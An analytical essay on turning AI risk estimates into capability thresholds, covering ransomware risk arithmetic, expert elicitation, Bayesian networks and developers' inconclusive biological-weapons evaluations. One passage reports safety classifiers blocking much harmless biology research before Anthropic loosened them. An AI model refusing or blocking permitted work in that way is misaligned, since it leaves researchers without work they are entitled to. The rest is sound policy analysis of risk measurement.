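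So they recommend that risk estimates inform capability thresholds, and that companies rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding what to release. An estimate above the limit might require the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more thorough tests. The company could also keep a capability threshold despite an estimate that the threshold is too high, if it had good reason to think the estimate was unreliable. This exception is very wide, since a company could call nearly any current estimate unreliable. One of their remedies is to have separate assessors estimate separate steps. An expert who estimates only how often attackers get into a network would find it harder to steer the overall risk estimate towards a convenient answer.

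### The ransomware example in numbers

Here is how a limit becomes a score for the ransomware group, with its steps of contact, entry and extortion. All the numbers are illustrative. Suppose such groups make 100 attempts a year. Contact succeeds half the time, entry succeeds in one in ten of the attempts that get that far, and one in five of the firms that lose control of their networks pays. Each success does $10 million of harm. Ignoring the losses of firms that refuse to pay, the expected harm per year is

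$$100 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 \times 10 \text{ million} = 10 \text{ million dollars}$$

A regulator sets the limit at $30 million a year. If AI helps only with entry, the harm reaches the limit when the entry rate $p$ satisfies

$$100 \times 0.5 \times p \times 0.2 \times 10 \text{ million} = 30 \text{ million, so } p = 0.3$$

Experts then judge which test result corresponds to an entry rate of 0.3. If they think that rate requires a model that scores 60% on a set of network-intrusion exercises, the crossing criterion is 60%.

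But AI might also bring in new criminals, or let each group attack more firms. If attempts rise to 150 a year, the same limit allows an entry rate of only 0.2. If the experts match that rate to a score of 40%, the criterion falls from 60% to 40%, even though the limit and their view of how much the model helps with entry have not changed.

The number of attempts presumably depends on the score too, so it's better to estimate both at several scores:

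| Benchmark score | Attempts a year | Entry rate | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 0.10 | $10 million |
| 20% | 120 | 0.14 | $16.8 million |
| 40% | 150 | 0.20 | $30 million |
| 60% | 180 | 0.30 | $54 million |

A developer that looked only at entry and kept the 60% criterion would be accepting nearly twice the limit.

The maximum entry rate also depends on whether the limit covers total or added harm. The $30 million here is total harm, including the $10 million that would have occurred without AI. If the regulator had meant $30 million of added harm, and attempts stayed at 100, the entry rate could rise to 0.4.

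Actual harm can also exceed the expected $30 million. With an average of three successful attacks a year, about 35% of years would have four or more, pushing harm above that figure. A regulator who wanted this to happen in no more than 5% of years would have to keep the average below about 1.4 successes. Even with only 100 attempts, that allows an entry rate of just 0.14, which corresponds to a score of 20% in the table rather than 60%.

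### How SaferAI gets the numbers

The French nonprofit SaferAI has developed a six-step method for supplying these inputs, described in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* tried out the approach on a single step of a scenario, and the six-step method extends it to whole scenarios.

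The modellers first choose the scenarios. In cybersecurity, combining existing lists of attackers, targets and kinds of attack gives 560 possible scenarios. The modellers drop the implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded military targets, and favour attacks that are already common or that AI seems likely to help with most.

Then they divide each scenario into quantities that experts can estimate: the number of attackers, the attempts each attacker makes in a year, the success rate of each step, and the damage per success. For example, the 100 ransomware attempts might be 20 groups making five attempts each. Experts estimate the number of groups and the attempts per group separately because AI could draw new people into crime without making existing groups any faster, or the reverse.

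A short list of steps saves the experts work and can improve their answers. Experts may have a good idea of how often state hackers get into a network but not know how the hackers do it. If the modeller asks about more detailed steps, the experts may have different routes in mind, so that their combined estimates don't describe any possible attack.

The third step is to estimate the no-AI baseline from incident reports, crime statistics and case studies, and have a specialist review it. Murray and colleagues tested one reviewer by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. This is mildly reassuring, but they tested only one reviewer, and a falsified number is probably easier to spot than an honest estimate that is too high by a factor of two.

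Next, the modellers choose evidence about what AI can do. They use benchmarks because trials with people are expensive and go out of date with each new model. A suitable benchmark must be relevant to the step, respected by researchers, and not saturated. The modellers must also be able to rank its tasks by difficulty, because their method of questioning the experts relies on that ranking.

The modellers pick about five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each one, they ask experts how likely a criminal group would be to succeed at a step if this were the hardest task its AI model could solve, rather than asking what a score of 60% would mean. "Could solve" means the model succeeds at the task more than nine times out of ten and mostly fails at anything harder. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those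 two. The experts then discuss their answers as a group and estimate again. The modellers can draw a curve through the final answers to cover capability levels in between.

Real models don't solve tasks in strict order of difficulty, which makes the conversion to a percentage score less direct than in the ransomware example. A model that scores 60% may have solved some hard tasks and missed easier ones, so somebody has to decide which task to treat as its limit.

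### Why the last step is a simulation

The sixth step combines the estimates. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from the range that expert considers plausible, and multiplies the values to get an expected yearly harm. It repeats this many times to produce a spread of possible answers.

Simply multiplying the experts' best guesses would give the wrong answer, because people tend to report the most likely value, and for quantities like damage the average can be much higher. For quantities with no natural upper limit, SaferAI uses a curve whose mean is

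$$\frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

where $m$ is the best guess and $a$ and $b$ are the ends of a curve that SaferAI fits to the expert's range.

Suppose an expert thinks a successful ransomware attack will most likely do $10 million of damage, and the expert's probability curve runs from $2 million to $60 million. The mean is then $17 million. With 100 attempts and a limit of $30 million a year, using the mean instead of the most likely value lowers the permitted entry rate from 0.3 to about 0.18.

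Taking all the values from one expert at a time also matters, because averaging each quantity across experts first can understate the risk. One expert might think a certain model would lead to 200 attempts a year and an entry rate of 0.3, while another thinks it would change nothing, leaving 100 attempts and a rate of 0.1. Averaging each quantity first gives 150 attempts and a rate of 0.2, which puts the model at the $30 million limit. Calculating the risk separately for each expert gives $60 million and $10 million a year, which average $35 million, so the model is over the limit.

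### Nine models of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The researchers estimated yearly losses in dollars at three levels of AI: no AI useful to attackers, the best systems of October 2025, and a system that can reliably do every task on the benchmarks Cybench and BountyBench. The 2025 level meant solving 55% of the tasks on Cybench (40 capture-the-flag challenges) and 12.5% of those on BountyBench (40 real flaws from bug bounty programmes).

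The 2025 systems raised the estimated losses in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing by amateurs. The estimated losses were significantly higher still at the highest level of AI. There was no simple pattern in who gained, and AI didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. The main reason for the increase also varied, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker.

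In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large firms, estimated losses fell when attackers used 2025 systems. A mediocre AI model may hinder an expert hacker, but the researchers attribute part of the fall to the estimates themselves. The baseline ranges extended far towards very large values, and some of the new ranges were much narrower, which lowered the average even where the best guess hardly changed.

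Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced most of these estimates. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. With ten quantities and five tasks for each, a single scenario could require 50 estimates per expert in each of two rounds, so the nine worked on only one scenario, ransomware against small firms. The researchers saved some work by leaving out steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time without AI. For the other scenarios, they had Claude play five invented experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

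Both human experts and Claude estimated the small-firm scenario, so their estimates can be compared. Claude's estimates of the success rates of individual steps were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so if the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage were each 70% lower, the total would be about 37 times lower. In the actual results, the human estimate of the increase in losses could be more than ten times Claude's. The researchers therefore suspect that the totals for the other scenarios are too low. That seems likely if the human estimates are accurate, but their accuracy is unknown.

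The human experts also disagreed a good deal with one another, mostly about the quantities with no upper limit, and they disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder. One expert's figure for AI-assisted attackers was a third of the baseline without AI. Another gave the same answer for every task linked to one quantity, whether the task the AI could solve was easy or very hard.

Experts whose estimates are far from the group average should perhaps be less confident, so the researchers compared each expert's distance from that average with the width of the ranges they gave. The correlation averaged 0.38 and varied from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts were apparently far from the average but not noticeably less sure of their estimates.

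In the human results for small-firm ransomware, the average loss was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated outcomes because a minority of very high draws pulled it up. If a regulator limited average losses, those draws would largely determine the crossing criterion, and replacing one or two experts could change it substantially. Limiting median losses would make the criterion more stable but give little weight to the severe outcomes that the limit is supposed to prevent.

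It's hard to tell whether the totals are too high or too low. The researchers assumed that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system and that defenders don't adapt, both of which push the estimates up. They also left out new kinds of attack and didn't model rare catastrophic losses separately, which probably pushes the estimates down. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage, and consider the estimates more useful for comparing risks and deciding what to work on first.

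### Bayesian networks and the state of the defences

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) compares SaferAI's approach with a method that uses Bayesian networks to set risk thresholds. Developers of both methods helped write the comparison. A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects in which each effect has a table giving its probability for every combination of its causes. The causes can include defences.

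Suppose the ransomware scenario covered all mid-sized firms, including those that have somebody watching the network at night. A model with a certain score gets the group in 40% of the time at unwatched firms and 5% of the time at watched ones (again, invented figures). If 40% of firms have a night watch, the overall entry rate is

$$0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.26$$

With 150 attempts a year, the limit allowed a rate of 0.2, so the model is over it. If 70% of firms had a night watch, the rate would be 0.155 and the same model would be under the limit. The criterion should therefore be a lower score in the first case than in the second, and a regulator couldn't tell from the score alone which case applied.

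This calculation assumes that the group picks its targets at random. If the group can tell which firms nobody is watching, it will attack those, and the entry rate will stay near 40% until few of them are left.

The main differences between the methods are:

| | SaferAI's scenarios | Bayesian network for thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | One kind of attack, step by step | The factors that jointly determine whether a threat exceeds a limit |
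| Result | A range of yearly losses for each scenario | A probability that can trigger a response, such as an audit or a pause in deployment |
| Defences | Held at the baseline | Included as causes |
| Main difficulty | Covering enough of the possible attacks | Filling in the probability tables |

The contrast is smaller than it looks in the table, because SaferAI's nine cyber models are also Bayesian networks, though fairly simple ones in which each step depends on the previous step and a benchmark score. SaferAI could add defences to them, but it would have to ask its experts even more questions.

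The number of probabilities needed rises quickly with the number of causes. An effect with three yes-or-no causes needs eight, and one with ten causes needs 1,024. A standard Bayesian network also can't contain loops, such as when more attacks lead firms to hire night staff, which leads attackers to change their methods. To represent a loop, the modeller has to extend the network, for instance with a separate copy of each factor for each period.

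Most current risk models treat their quantities as independent to keep the work manageable. Jackson and colleagues think this is rarely justified, since an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection. But ten quantities form 45 pairs that could be related, and estimating how strongly each pair is related adds more guesses to the model.

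The comparison draws on a workshop of 22 experts, who expected the field to need several risk models for the same danger rather than a single very detailed model. If models with different assumptions lead to similar criteria, a developer can be more confident in those criteria; otherwise, the developer learns which assumption matters.

Workshop participants also noted that, because any set of scenarios leaves some out, many current methods may actually be producing lower bounds on risk. A lower bound above the limit means the risk is too high, but if the lower bound is below the limit, the true risk could still be on either side. Jackson and colleagues therefore say that using a risk model to enforce a threshold may require conservative assumptions and an upper bound, while a rough estimate may be good enough for deciding which safeguards to build first.

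### A forecast of biological risk

Ransomware risk is relatively easy to quantify because attacks are frequent. Biological attacks have almost no record to build a baseline from, except that large ones have been very rare. The alternative is to ask people to forecast the harm directly.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey of 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events. They estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%. The institute also asked what the chance would be if AI achieved certain test results, and the median expert's estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

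A forecast like this links a test result directly to a probability of harm. For example, a regulator willing to accept an increase of at most half a percentage point could use the virology result as a crossing criterion, because the estimated increase of 1.2 points exceeds that limit.

Most of the experts thought AI wouldn't reach this result until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 reached it in April 2025, before the survey came out, in tests by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. The capability forecast was therefore at least five years too late.

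The 1.5% doesn't depend on the date, so it could still be right, but there is some reason to doubt it. People who believed the result was years away may have imagined an AI system that could do much more than answer virology questions, and might have given a lower figure for o3. Or they may have underestimated AI in general, in which case their risk estimate could be too low.

Unlike the capability forecast, the risk forecast is almost impossible to check. The chance of getting through ten years without such an epidemic is 86% if the true risk is 1.5% a year and 97% if it is 0.3%, so a decade without one would do little to show which estimate is right.

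The survey may be more useful for comparing responses to the risk. The median expert thought that compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders and stronger safeguards on AI models would together bring the risk back down to about 0.4%. Even if both percentages are several times too high, the experts could still be right that these measures would remove most of the added risk.

### The objection of false precision

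Many workshop participants doubted that detailed risk models are worth the effort when the data are so poor. As Jackson and colleagues put it, extra detail can give a "false sense of accuracy". Researchers also can't validate the models in the usual way, by comparing predictions with outcomes, because the catastrophes they describe haven't happened.

In the ransomware example, if the damage per attack were ten times the estimate, the limit would allow an entry rate of only 0.03, which is lower than the rate without any AI. Estimates from human experts and Claude in SaferAI's study sometimes differed by about a factor of ten. With a disagreement that large, one side would conclude that the risk was already unacceptable, while the other might see no reason for concern at any score on the benchmark.

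SaferAI replies that leaving out the numbers doesn't remove the uncertainty. A company that sets its criterion at 60% because that feels like significant help has still accepted the harm that comes with 60%, which was $54 million a year in the table above. If the company considers that too much harm but keeps the criterion, it must believe the experts have overestimated the rise in attempts, the damage from attacks, or the model's help with entry. Until it writes down numbers, nobody can tell which of these it believes, or argue with it.

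Murray and colleagues add that numbers can turn out to be wrong, unlike words such as "significantly". If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures show no change, reviewers know something needs fixing. Checking predictions against yearly figures works for common crimes like ransomware but not for rare events, as the epidemic forecast shows. Even for common crimes, the figures are patchy and it's hard to tell which attacks involved AI.

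The reply gives a convincing reason to write the estimates down, but a much less convincing reason to base decisions on them. Precise figures can make a weak argument look strong, and they are easy to manipulate. A company that wanted a lenient criterion could reduce its estimates of attempts and damage by a third each. Few outsiders would notice these changes, but the estimated harm would fall by more than half.

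A sensible compromise is to calculate the criterion several times with different plausible inputs. If nearly all the results fall between 40% and 60%, the developer can act when a model scores 40%. If they are spread across the benchmark's whole range, the risk estimate can't be used to set a score, and the developer has to fall back on expert judgement about the capability, which is roughly what Koessler and colleagues recommend for now. Comparing the results also shows where better evidence would help. If most of the spread comes from the number of attempts, a better hacking benchmark won't narrow it much, and the money would be better spent on finding out how many criminal groups there are and what limits the number of firms they attack.

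## Biological weapons thresholds and inconclusive tests

Developers have had to rely on expert judgement most openly in biology. They have published more test results for biological weapons than for most other dangers, and those results have repeatedly left them unsure whether a model had crossed the threshold.

### The wording of the thresholds

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a lower threshold for help with known weapons and a higher one that mainly concerns new weapons. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) and has since reworded both thresholds, so the table also gives the wording in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

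| Policy | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain weapons and use them | Substantially helps state programmes that have moderate resources and expert teams |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The same, but only for chemical and biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Can stand in for the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a novel weapon |
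| OpenAI, since April 2025 | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or carries out the whole process for a regulated or novel one without human help |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's higher thresholds differ more than they seem to. Suppose a model connected to laboratory equipment could produce a known, regulated biological agent from start to finish on its own. OpenAI would have to rate the model Critical and halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. At Anthropic, the same model would cross only the lower threshold, because the weapon isn't novel.

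The policies also differ in what happens when the evidence is mixed. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. OpenAI's framework has no such default, though OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold. If deeper research, such as expert red-teaming (attempts by specialists to draw out dangerous help) or laboratory studies, is also inconclusive, the framework leaves the decision to the Safety Advisory Group's judgement.

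### What Anthropic found in Claude Opus 4

In the system card for Opus 4, Anthropic listed these tests for the lower threshold, most of them with a line set in advance:

| Test | Line | Opus 4's result |
|---|---|---|
| Trial of novices writing plans to acquire a weapon | Uplift of 5 times or more adds significant risk; 2.8 times or less is acceptable | 2.53 times |
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules the capability out; above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72% |
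| Virology questions with images | The experts' average of 22.1% | Above the line, as was the older Sonnet 3.7 |
| Questions about biological weapons | Beats experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Getting past DNA order screening | A workable design that evades several screening methods | Not reached |
| Four parts of LAB-Bench | Human level on all four | Human level on three |
| Expert red-teaming | None | Substantially more risk in some steps, with critical errors remaining |

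The results were mixed. The image questions were already saturated. Opus 4 scored just above the threshold for ruling the capability in on one virology task, and between the rule-out and rule-in thresholds on the other. On the weapons questions, it did slightly worse than two older models, but Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable.

The trial with people is the most informative result and the strangest. Groups of eight to ten participants had up to two days to write a plan. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte gave an average of 25% to the control group, 42% to the group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, and 63% to the group with Opus 4. Every participant made at least one critical error. Opus 4 raised scores to about 2.5 times the control group's, which was below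 the 2.8 times that Anthropic had called acceptable, but Anthropic concluded that it was too close to rule the capability out.

This was a reasonable way to treat such a small trial, because an uplift above 2.8 was quite possible. Anthropic reported both averages as plus or minus 13 points. If that is the spread among the about nine people in each group, a rough 95% interval for the uplift runs from 1.8 to 3.6. If it is the uncertainty in the averages themselves, the interval is much wider.

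The upper line was less sensible. It required an uplift of 5, but the control group scored 25%, so even a perfect score would have been an uplift of only 4. Anthropic gave an alternative, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If this means the difference between the two groups' scores, it was also impossible, because the group with the model would have had to score 105%. If it means that group's score alone, it required 80%. So on the first reading, no result could have ruled the capability in.

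Anthropic attributed both thresholds to its "threat analysis". It didn't show in the card how it derived either number, but it did explain why using them was cautious. Writing a plan is easier than carrying it out, which takes materials, persistence and hands-on skill, so an uplift of 2.8 on paper probably means less in reality. Anthropic didn't know how much less. Its estimates relied on a probabilistic model, and the experts it surveyed disagreed about how much of a barrier laboratory skill is.

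### Safeguards as a precaution

In May 2025 Anthropic released Opus 4 with its stronger ASL-3 safeguards, which include *classifiers*, programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* quotes Anthropic calling this a "precautionary and provisional action". Anthropic was following its own rule for models that it couldn't show were below the capability threshold.

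OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 without a written rule to follow. It treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and use software for its user, as High capability in biology. It acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic was the only one of seven developers that had published a controlled trial with people by July 2025.

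Precautionary safeguards also block some legitimate biology research. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the classifiers for Claude Fable 5, a later and more capable model, blocked so much harmless work that Anthropic cut its biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026. The model still refuses work that could serve either research or weapons in fields such as virology and toxicology. Organisations whose research the safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 obstruct can apply to a verification programme, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026).

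Provisional safeguards also tend to stay in place, because later models are usually more capable. A developer that couldn't show one model was below the threshold will rarely be able to show it for the next. Anthropic now commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections.

### Moving on to novel weapons

After Anthropic stopped trying to rule out the lower threshold for its strongest models, it put more effort into the higher one. For Claude Opus 4.5, it added red-teaming with CAISI, a US government body that tests AI models, and a virology uplift trial aimed at the higher threshold. It no longer listed the trial of acquisition plans.

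These harder tests have become less reassuring too. *Section 2*, an outsider's notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, records that participants using that model averaged 4.3 critical errors in a virology trial, compared with 6.6 for those using Claude Opus 4.6. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that the next version, Mythos 5, had not crossed the higher threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

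The *System card* for Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, has the same split. Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1, the threshold for non-novel weapons, but not CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. It argues that Opus 5.5 differs only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still has several of the weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying in that model. Those weaknesses limit how well it can substitute for scarce experts.

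Arguing from a disqualifying weakness is better than arguing from an average score, because if every path to a novel weapon requires something the model can't do, its other scores don't matter. But the threshold concerns a team using the model, and Anthropic's example of such a team has millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates. A weakness that stops the model working alone might not stop a team whose members can spot its mistakes. The weakness is therefore disqualifying only if such a team also lacks the missing skill.

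### The laboratory trial of Hong and colleagues

The obvious way to test the lower threshold is to put novices in a laboratory. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial of this kind, with 153 novices and AI models from mid-2025. About four of the 77 novices with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, as did about five of the 76 without it (6.6%), so the outcome depended on nine people.

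A trial of this size could detect only a large effect. If AI had raised the completion rate fivefold, to about a third of the novices, the trial would almost certainly have shown it. If AI had doubled the rate to 13%, fewer than a third of such trials would have shown a statistically significant difference. The trial would have had a good chance of showing one only if more than 20% of the AI group had finished.

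In an analysis they chose after the results were in, Hong and colleagues pooled the individual tasks and estimated that AI made novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have somewhat reduced the novices' chances or more than doubled them. The interval also includes 2.53, the uplift that Opus 4 gave on written plans, though scores on a written plan and success in the lab are different measures.

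So the trial is fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. It's weak evidence about smaller effects, which could still matter if many people tried. It can't show how much a 2026 model would help the same novices.

### The zone of ambiguity

The same month, Anthropic (2026) described its position on biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results weren't enough to argue strongly that it was high. Anthropic had also supported a long laboratory trial, which it didn't name, and found the results ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time such studies finished.

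Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a claim after new evidence, explains how a model can pass test after test and leave the developer almost as unsure as before. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model can significantly help novices. It runs an easy test, which 95% of capable models pass, but so do 60% of incapable ones. Out of 100 such models, 20 would be capable and 19 of those would pass. Of the 80 incapable models, 48 would pass. The probability that a model which passes is capable is therefore

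$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.95}{0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.19}{0.67} \approx 28\%$$

Now suppose there is also a hard test, which 60% of capable models and 5% of incapable ones pass. Starting from 20% each time, the results would be:

| Test | Probability after a pass | Probability after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 28% | 3% |
| Hard | 75% | 9.5% |

The easy test is very good at clearing weak models, but it became nearly useless once models started to pass it. The hard test is better at showing that a model is dangerous but worse at showing that it's safe, since 40% of capable models fail it.

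Running more easy tests doesn't help much either, because several written virology tests probably measure much the same knowledge, and a model that passes one will tend to pass the others. Passing three independent tests would raise the probability from 20% to about 50%, but passing three overlapping ones could leave it barely above the 28% reached after one. A long list of passed tests in a system card can therefore look like much stronger evidence than it is.

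Whether a result is inconclusive also depends on how serious a mistake would be. A developer worried enough about missing a crossed threshold to act on a 5% probability that the model has crossed it would keep the safeguards even after the model failed the hard test. A developer with a 20% cut-off could drop them after the same result.

Slow tests have a further problem. Say the hard test is a laboratory trial that takes most of a year, and the model fails, which lowers the probability to 9.5%. By then the developer has a new model. If there is a 15% chance that the new model has gained the capability, assuming the old one lacked it, the probability for the new model is

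$$0.095 + 0.905 \times 0.15 \approx 23\%$$

This is higher than the 20% the developer started with, even though the trial worked as intended and gave a reassuring answer.

### What to do with an inconclusive result

Precautionary safeguards are the only response that protects people while the uncertainty lasts. They make sense when their burden is small compared with the harm they might prevent. Anthropic found the burden of ASL-3 reasonable but warned that the measures it had planned for higher levels might not be. It had also hoped that crossing a threshold would help it convince governments and rival companies to act, but found that "we can't rule it out" was a weak argument for action.

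Harder tests are the best way to reduce the uncertainty, provided an incapable model would fail them. A test that asks for more obscure facts may only measure memory. In biology, a suitable test usually requires paying experts or volunteers to work with the model. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, noted that the judgement on novel weapons depended heavily on such labour-intensive evaluations. The newest automated test it could find for that threshold had appeared in May 2026, three months before the model's release.

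Longer and larger trials would measure uplift most directly. A trial like Hong and colleagues' would need more than 600 novices, about four times as many as it had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% success rate. Using tasks that about a third of novices can finish unaided would require far fewer participants, because there would be more successes to compare, but the results would be less informative about the hardest steps. Any one model will soon be out of date, so such trials are probably more useful for checking the quick tests than for judging that model.

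A developer can also redefine the threshold, as Anthropic did for novel weapons on 26 May 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier wording concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the new wording concerns whether a model can substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, according to the same source. The new wording is easier to test, since evaluators can compare a model with particular experts, but the threshold also looks harder to cross. Within weeks, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers but did not cross the threshold. That conclusion would have been much harder to defend under the old wording, unless the help was only with known weapons.

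A developer may have a legitimate reason to reword a threshold when a model is close to it, because it may have learned only then what the old wording failed to capture. The simplest safeguard against rewording a threshold just to avoid crossing it is to judge the next model under both wordings and publish both results. If the results differ, readers can see that the difference comes from the definition rather than the model.

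Once a model has passed the easy tests, it makes sense to apply the safeguards first, then run the hardest test that can finish before the next release. Redefining the threshold should come last, because it is the only one of these responses that can settle whether the model has crossed the threshold without anyone learning more about the model.

### Whether the tests supported the conclusions

When Anthropic activated ASL-3, Epoch AI asked whether the company's evaluations supported the decision. A sceptic could reasonably argue that they didn't, because the uplift was below the acceptable limit, every participant made a critical error, and Opus 4 beat the experts on only about half of the weapons questions. The later laboratory trial found no clear benefit from models of the same generation.

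Anthropic had claimed only that it couldn't show Opus 4 was safe enough, and a result just under the threshold, from a trial with so few people, was sufficient to support that claim. The objection would be a good one if Anthropic had claimed that the model was dangerous. The sceptic could still argue that the rule is too cautious, but that argument is about the burden of safeguards rather than the tests.

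Some conclusions that a model had not crossed a threshold are harder to defend. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 64% on the two virology tasks, and Anthropic's own scheme called for more evaluation when scores fell between 50% and 80%. Anthropic instead observed that the model was below the line for ruling the capability in, which doesn't rule the capability out, and released the model with ordinary safeguards. Anthropic had better grounds elsewhere in the card. The model's uplift was 1.70, close to Sonnet 3.7's 1.53, and red-teamers found the two models similar. Anthropic also planned further testing, though it didn't expect the result to change the decision.

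The gentic.news article about Mythos 5 argues more generally that the difficulty of measurement biases companies towards finding that a threshold has not been crossed. If a developer needs strong evidence to declare a crossing, and that evidence is slow and expensive to get, the developer will usually default to "not crossed". The article proposes intermediate warning levels, which would work much like alert thresholds.

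Anthropic's policy for the higher threshold is to extend ASL-3-strength protections to more uses. It deployed expanded biological safeguards on Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 without declaring that either had crossed the threshold, so the disputed label made little difference to the protection for users of those models. Anthropic was less consistent with Claude Opus 5, which it released in July 2026 with lighter biology classifiers than Fable 5. thezvi judged Opus 5 marginally better at virology than Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 but without its restrictions, and asked why Fable needed the stronger classifiers if Opus 5 didn't. Anthropic's reason was that Opus 5 wasted effort checking its own work and over-engineered its answers. A competent user could probably compensate for both faults, so they seem a weak reason for lighter safeguards.

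Anthropic also keeps some biological results and thresholds private because they are sensitive, though it shares the full assessment with its outside testers. Sensitivity is a fair reason to withhold test questions and participants' plans, but a much weaker reason to withhold how the company arrived at 2.8 and 5. The reasoning behind an acceptable ratio could probably be published without helping anyone build a weapon.

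## Revising the risk model after an evaluation, and the evaluation after a revision

The biological tests mostly left developers unsure. In cybersecurity the evidence of 2026 was clearer, and some of it showed that a risk model had a wrong number in it or overlooked a way for harm to start. To learn from evidence like that, a developer has to go round a loop:

1. Record what the risk model predicts, before testing.
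2. Compare the prediction with the result.
3. Decide whether the error lies in the test, in a parameter (one of the risk model's numbers) or in the structure (its steps and how they connect).
4. Revise whichever was wrong.
5. Derive new tests from the revised risk model.
6. Re-examine the decisions that relied on the old one.

A developer should write down the range of results its risk model predicts before running the evaluation, because once a result is in, it is easy to explain why the model allowed for it. A developer who writes down ranges for ten quantities, with 90% confidence in each, should expect about one result to fall outside its range even if the risk model is sound, so one miss is a reason to look at that quantity. If the model is sound and misses are independent, three or more would happen only about 7% of the time, so that many is a reason to doubt the whole model.

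### A criterion on the wrong step

In the ransomware example, 100 attempts a year, with success rates of 0.5 for contact, 0.1 for entry and 0.2 for extortion, caused $10 million of expected harm, below the limit of $30 million. The developer based its criterion for crossing the threshold on entry, the step with the lowest success rate.

Suppose the developer also runs the proxy task for extortion, in which volunteers look for damaging documents and bargain with a professional negotiator who plays the firm (the numbers are still invented). The developer predicts that the firm will pay in 20% of negotiations without the model and 25% with it. The results are 20% and 80%. If real firms gave in as often, the expected harm per year would be

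$$100 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.8 \times 10 \text{ million} = 40 \text{ million dollars}$$

This is above the limit. But the model hasn't met the written criterion, because the developer put the criterion on the wrong step, network intrusion, and the model's score on those exercises hasn't changed.

A stricter entry criterion wouldn't have helped. If firms pay 80% of the time, the entry rate has to stay below 0.075 to keep the harm within the limit, and it is already 0.1 without any AI.

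Some arithmetic at the start would have revealed the gap. Raising a step's success rate from $p$ to 1 multiplies the harm by $1/p$. The limit is three times the baseline, so any step with a success rate below one in three could break it alone. Contact, at 0.5, can only double the harm, but entry could multiply it by ten and extortion by five, so extortion needed a criterion as well as entry.

Before changing anything, the developer has to locate the error. The control group is the best check on the test. Its members got the firm to pay 20% of the time, which matches the rate in the risk model, so the simulated firm seems about as reluctant to pay as a real one. If they had succeeded 60% of the time, the simulation would be too easy. The developer could then roughly correct the result by assuming that the AI model multiplies the odds of payment by the same factor in both settings. Going from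 60% to 80% multiplies the odds by about 2.7, which would raise a real firm's chance of paying from 20% to 40%. The expected harm would then be $20 million, and the AI model would be under the limit after all.

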